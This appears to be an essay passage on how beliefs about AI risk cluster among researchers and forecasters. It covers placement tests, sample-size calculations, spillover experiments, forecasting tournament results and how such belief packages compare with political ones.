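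Participants often mispredicted their colleagues' views. For example, a large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but participants thought this idea was much more popular than it was. So even specialists can misjudge what their colleagues think, and some may be conforming to a consensus that doesn't exist.

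However, these predictions were about the whole field, not camps within it. A participant could correctly predict that half of all researchers accept one statement and half accept another without knowing whether the same people accept both.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022, has more suitable data. Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that participants gave their own long-range forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organizers rewarded accurate predictions of others' forecasts because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends this method, called reciprocal scoring, for topics where ordinary scoring is difficult.

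Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Participants who predicted others well also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the five experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict others' forecasts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent among all the AI experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already know their friends' opinions.

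The Forecasting Research Institute could run a rough placement test on these data by checking whether forecasts on separate subjects correlate more closely among people who predicted both groups well. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who thought AI was more dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The argument that AI will seek power doesn't explain this correlation, although expecting AI to help terrorists make a virus could explain part of the link with biological risk.

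Part of the correlation may come from how people use numbers. A commenter on the announcement points out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. If some people are comfortable writing 0.001 percent and others rarely go below 1 percent, their estimates will correlate across all the disasters on the list. A placement test should therefore include some questions that people answer in words.

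Experts' predictions about their own group can sometimes be accurate on average. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI research and policy experts predicted their group's median answer to a question about how many citizens would come to believe in digital minds. Their average prediction was 53.9 percent, and the actual median was 57.5 percent. But most of the individual predictions could still have been inaccurate, and a placement test depends on those.

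Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the average answers as the probabilities of each scenario. But someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" hasn't given a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, as recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

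### How many people would it take?

Small samples make correlations very uncertain. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into a number z, whose errors are easier to work with:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of people. Field's survey had 111 participants, and the weakest correlation shown as a line in the network diagram was .25, so z is .255 and its standard error is .096. The 95 percent interval for z is .255 ± 1.96 × .096, or .067 to .444. Converted back to correlations, the interval is about .07 to .42.

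The survey results are consistent with any correlation from .07 to .42. At the low end, the two beliefs are almost unrelated, and at the high end, they are more closely related than opinions on different foreign issues were among the congressional candidates Converse studied. If only 86 people answered both questions, the interval is slightly wider, from .04 to .44.

A placement test needs more people because it compares correlations between groups. Suppose two beliefs correlate at .30 among researchers who place the camps correctly and at .10 among those who don't. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the survey would need about 360 people in each group. At Field's response rate of about 10 percent, that means 7,200 invitations. Michael and colleagues got usable answers from only 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers eligible for their survey. At that rate, the test would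 take 14,400 invitations, more than twice the number of eligible researchers.

Getting a large survey sample of AI researchers is difficult but possible. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in general and received 4,260 responses. Adding a few placement questions to a survey of that size would probably be more useful than running another small survey devoted to AI risk.

Even then, the answers may contain less information than the same number of answers from unconnected people, because colleagues influence one another and work in similar places for similar reasons. If participants came in teams of ten, with a correlation of .2 between teammates' answers, 111 people would give about as precise an average as 40 unconnected people. Estimates of the correlations between beliefs could lose precision in the same way.

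### Changing one belief at a time

In a spillover experiment, researchers change one opinion and check whether others follow. Coppock and Green explain that the change must be real, large enough to trace, and caused by something that bears on only one issue. Studies of political events such as the September 11 attacks had trouble meeting the last condition, because a big event can affect many opinions directly. The release of a powerful new AI model has the same problem, since it may directly change what people think about timelines, control and regulation at once.

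An experiment could avoid this by using a short text about how quickly AI is improving at one kind of work that doesn't mention control or danger. If readers then expected AGI sooner but kept the same view of off switches, that view evidently didn't depend on their timelines. If both changed, the text might have affected each belief separately.

Existing studies don't isolate a belief in this way. Field randomly assigned people texts to read, but the texts that argued for concern covered AI's dangers broadly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, who presumably heard several parts of the argument in one evening. Their estimates of the risk were also unusually high before the event, averaging a 50.5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers who answered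 a similar question in 2023.

Sample size is again a serious problem. By a common rule, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people, where d is the expected effect in standard deviations. Coppock and Green's op-eds changed elite opinions on the subjects they covered by 0.22 standard deviations, which an experiment could detect with about 330 people per group. Detecting spillover a quarter as large would require about 5,300 per group, or more than 10,000 people in all. Measuring everyone's opinions beforehand could cut the total by about half, but that would still be most of the NLP researchers Michael and colleagues counted.

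But on some questions about AI, a change in one belief should logically affect another much more, and participants have said by how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of people died within five years. Political scientists rarely have such predictions to test, but the institute could survey the same experts again as they learn how fast AI is progressing and check whether they change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

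### Other places and older texts

If logic connects two beliefs about AI, they should go together wherever people understand the argument, whereas a connection that people learn from those around them may be strong in one country or research field and absent in another.

In LEAP, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the idea that each profession has its own view of AI, but it doesn't show whether beliefs are equally connected in each profession. Economists and computer scientists could give the same median forecasts even if the economists split into two camps, each with a consistent set of views, while the computer scientists held every combination of views.

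Comparisons between countries are harder to make with existing data. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 58 percent of participants were from the United States and 3 percent, or about ten people, were from China. If Chinese and American researchers hold the same set of beliefs, they may have reasoned alike or read the same essays. A larger Chinese sample would therefore help most if it included researchers who don't follow the American debate.

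Researchers could also trace the package back through old texts, as Noel did with American opinion writers. This requires dated writing by people who discussed several questions about AI, preferably from before recognizable camps formed. Koçak and colleagues have shown that language models can code many arguments about AI, but the podcast interviews in their study only go back to 2018.

Using language models to identify writers' opinions could create the pattern that researchers are looking for. A model trained on the whole debate can predict which positions usually go together. If researchers ask it what a writer probably thought about a question the writer never addressed, it may give the usual answer. They could reduce the problem by giving the model one passage at a time, without the writer's name, and recording only stated opinions.

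Noel could also compare writers' positions with votes in Congress. The closest thing in AI may be signatures on public statements, such as the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a signature is less informative than a vote, because a person who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording or never seen the statement.

### Forecasts that events can settle

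Many beliefs about AI are forecasts, and some of them turn out to be right or wrong within a few years. Waiting doesn't settle moral questions in politics, such as whether abortion is wrong. Packages of beliefs about AI could therefore be less durable than political ones, because events should force people to revise the parts that fail.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities participants assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

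| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups, and it surprised the superforecasters more. Taken alone, these results favor the group that was more worried about AI. But across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting technology to advance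 quickly was a good guide to AI and a bad guide to hydrogen. (The experts on each subject were different people, so this doesn't show that any one of them made both forecasts.)

Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so neither the skeptics nor the worriers were generally better at short-term forecasting.

It is less clear whether anyone changed their view of the larger risk after these results. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, long before AI reached gold-medal standard. The institute compared their accuracy with the risk estimates they had already given. That comparison can't show whether a superforecaster who thought the medal very unlikely now considers extinction more likely. Asking the same people again would be one of the easiest ways to learn whether their beliefs are dynamically constrained.

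There is some evidence that people revise related beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times moved by no more than one point.

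Predicted dates for AGI seem to change more easily. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a number of forecasters and finds that nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. But an important technology isn't necessarily dangerous, and a person can change their timeline several times without reconsidering whether AI can be controlled.

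Years without a catastrophe won't settle the dispute either. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the median expert gave 0.35 percent. No catastrophe by 2030 is therefore only 1.003 times (0.9999 ÷ 0.9965) as likely on the superforecasters' view, so someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right should barely change their mind if that happens. Even if there is still no catastrophe by 2050, for which the forecasts were 0.73 and 5 percent, that person should only move from 50 to about 51 percent in favor of the superforecasters.

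Political disputes also suggest that settling a fact may not end the argument. American partisans disagree about things anyone can look up, such as whether the economy grew under a particular president. And people who accept a correction may keep the opinion it seemed to undermine, as in Trump and White's experiment on inequality. A skeptic can likewise accept that AI has won a gold medal in mathematics and say that solving equations has nothing to do with wanting power. This may be a good argument, so a researcher who sees no change in the skeptic's other beliefs can't assume the skeptic is being stubborn.

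### Camps without parties

A placement test asks respondents where the parties stand on an issue, so it requires parties with clear positions. Freeder and colleagues used only surveys from periods when the parties' positions were distinct, prominent and fairly constant. The test is hard to apply to AI because no comparable organization guides half the population's views on questions such as off switches.

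Experts disagree about which AI risk matters most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned about over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization, at 23.5 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent. The experts share some priorities, but it would be hard to describe them as two parties.

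Camps can still serve as reference points even though they aren't parties. Elder and O'Brian found that many Americans knew where unions or business owners stood even when they couldn't place the parties. AI researchers might also know what well-known writers think. A survey could ask them to place Narayanan and Kapoor, or Yudkowsky and Soares, instead of a "typical" researcher, and check the answers against what these writers have published. Some people already use published works as labels for worldviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview."

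Famous writers may be unrepresentative reference points, though. A moderate researcher could correctly identify Yudkowsky's position on every question and still learn nothing about what her own colleagues expect her to believe. The "schools of thought" that the institute plans to look for in the LEAP forecasts might be better reference points, if they stay similar from year to year.

### Jobs, newcomers and a small community

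People often take jobs in AI safety because they are worried about AI, while most voters don't earn their living from their political opinions. Recruitment may therefore explain much of the agreement among colleagues in AI safety.

The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes figures from the report that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Members of that movement often worry about AI. Another commenter points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, some of the gap between the groups reflects who was willing to spend months discussing existential risk.

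Politicians, like AI researchers, choose their work partly for their opinions, and Converse's candidates for Congress were not a random sample of educated Americans. AI researchers are therefore better compared with politicians than with voters, but politicians' constraint is also harder to explain than voters'.

Researchers could separate recruitment from influence by interviewing people before they choose whether to join. An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could select some by lottery, then survey winners and losers a year later. If the winners' beliefs had become more closely connected than the losers', especially on unlinked questions, the fellowship would be the likely reason. Comparing fellows with people who never applied would provide much weaker evidence.

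Packages of beliefs about AI are also much newer than political ones, and far fewer people hold them. American writers took decades to connect race with economics, and the parties took longer. A correlation between beliefs about AI in 2026 may disappear as people learn more, or strengthen as the camps become better known. Because so few people hold these beliefs, one persuasive book or a respected researcher's change of mind could alter the whole pattern.

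The youth of AI worldviews is also an advantage, because researchers can still interview the people who first put the ideas together. Political scientists have to reconstruct the origin of most belief packages from old magazines and votes. LEAP surveys its panel every month and is due to continue until 2028. If it added a few questions about where each camp stands, it could show whether people adopt a view after they learn that their camp holds it, as Lenz's voters did. The panel has only a little over 300 experts, but surveying the same people repeatedly reveals changes that a single large survey can't.

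### One standard of truth

Two voters who agree on all the facts can still disagree about taxes without either being mistaken, because one cares more about equality and the other about liberty. By contrast, a catastrophe caused by AI will either happen or not, and how much someone values liberty doesn't affect which. If a person's estimate of the risk is high because she dislikes technology companies, or low because she admires them, her reasoning is flawed. Finding that values explain why a set of beliefs occur together is therefore a more serious criticism of beliefs about AI risk than of political beliefs.

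Political disagreements are more about values and disagreements about AI risk are more about facts, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. Much of politics is about facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and many questions about AI are partly about values. These include whether AIs deserve moral consideration, how much risk is acceptable for a cure for cancer, and whether a lasting fall in human well-being counts as a catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests' disagreements about existential risk and found that about 16 percent were about values, almost the same as the share of premises that were about values. The share was lower among the disagreements at the root.

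People also can't tell from a common standard alone which estimate meets it. A single event can't establish whether its probability was 1 percent or 20 percent, and two people with the same evidence may reasonably start from different assumptions.

People can also disagree about the size of the risk but agree about what to do. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet Hadshar and the institute found that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing various disasters, and the largest share of 100 new researchers' time. A superforecaster can think, without contradiction, that extinction is very unlikely and that too few people are working to prevent it, so a survey that uses support for AI safety work to identify the concerned camp will misclassify some skeptics.
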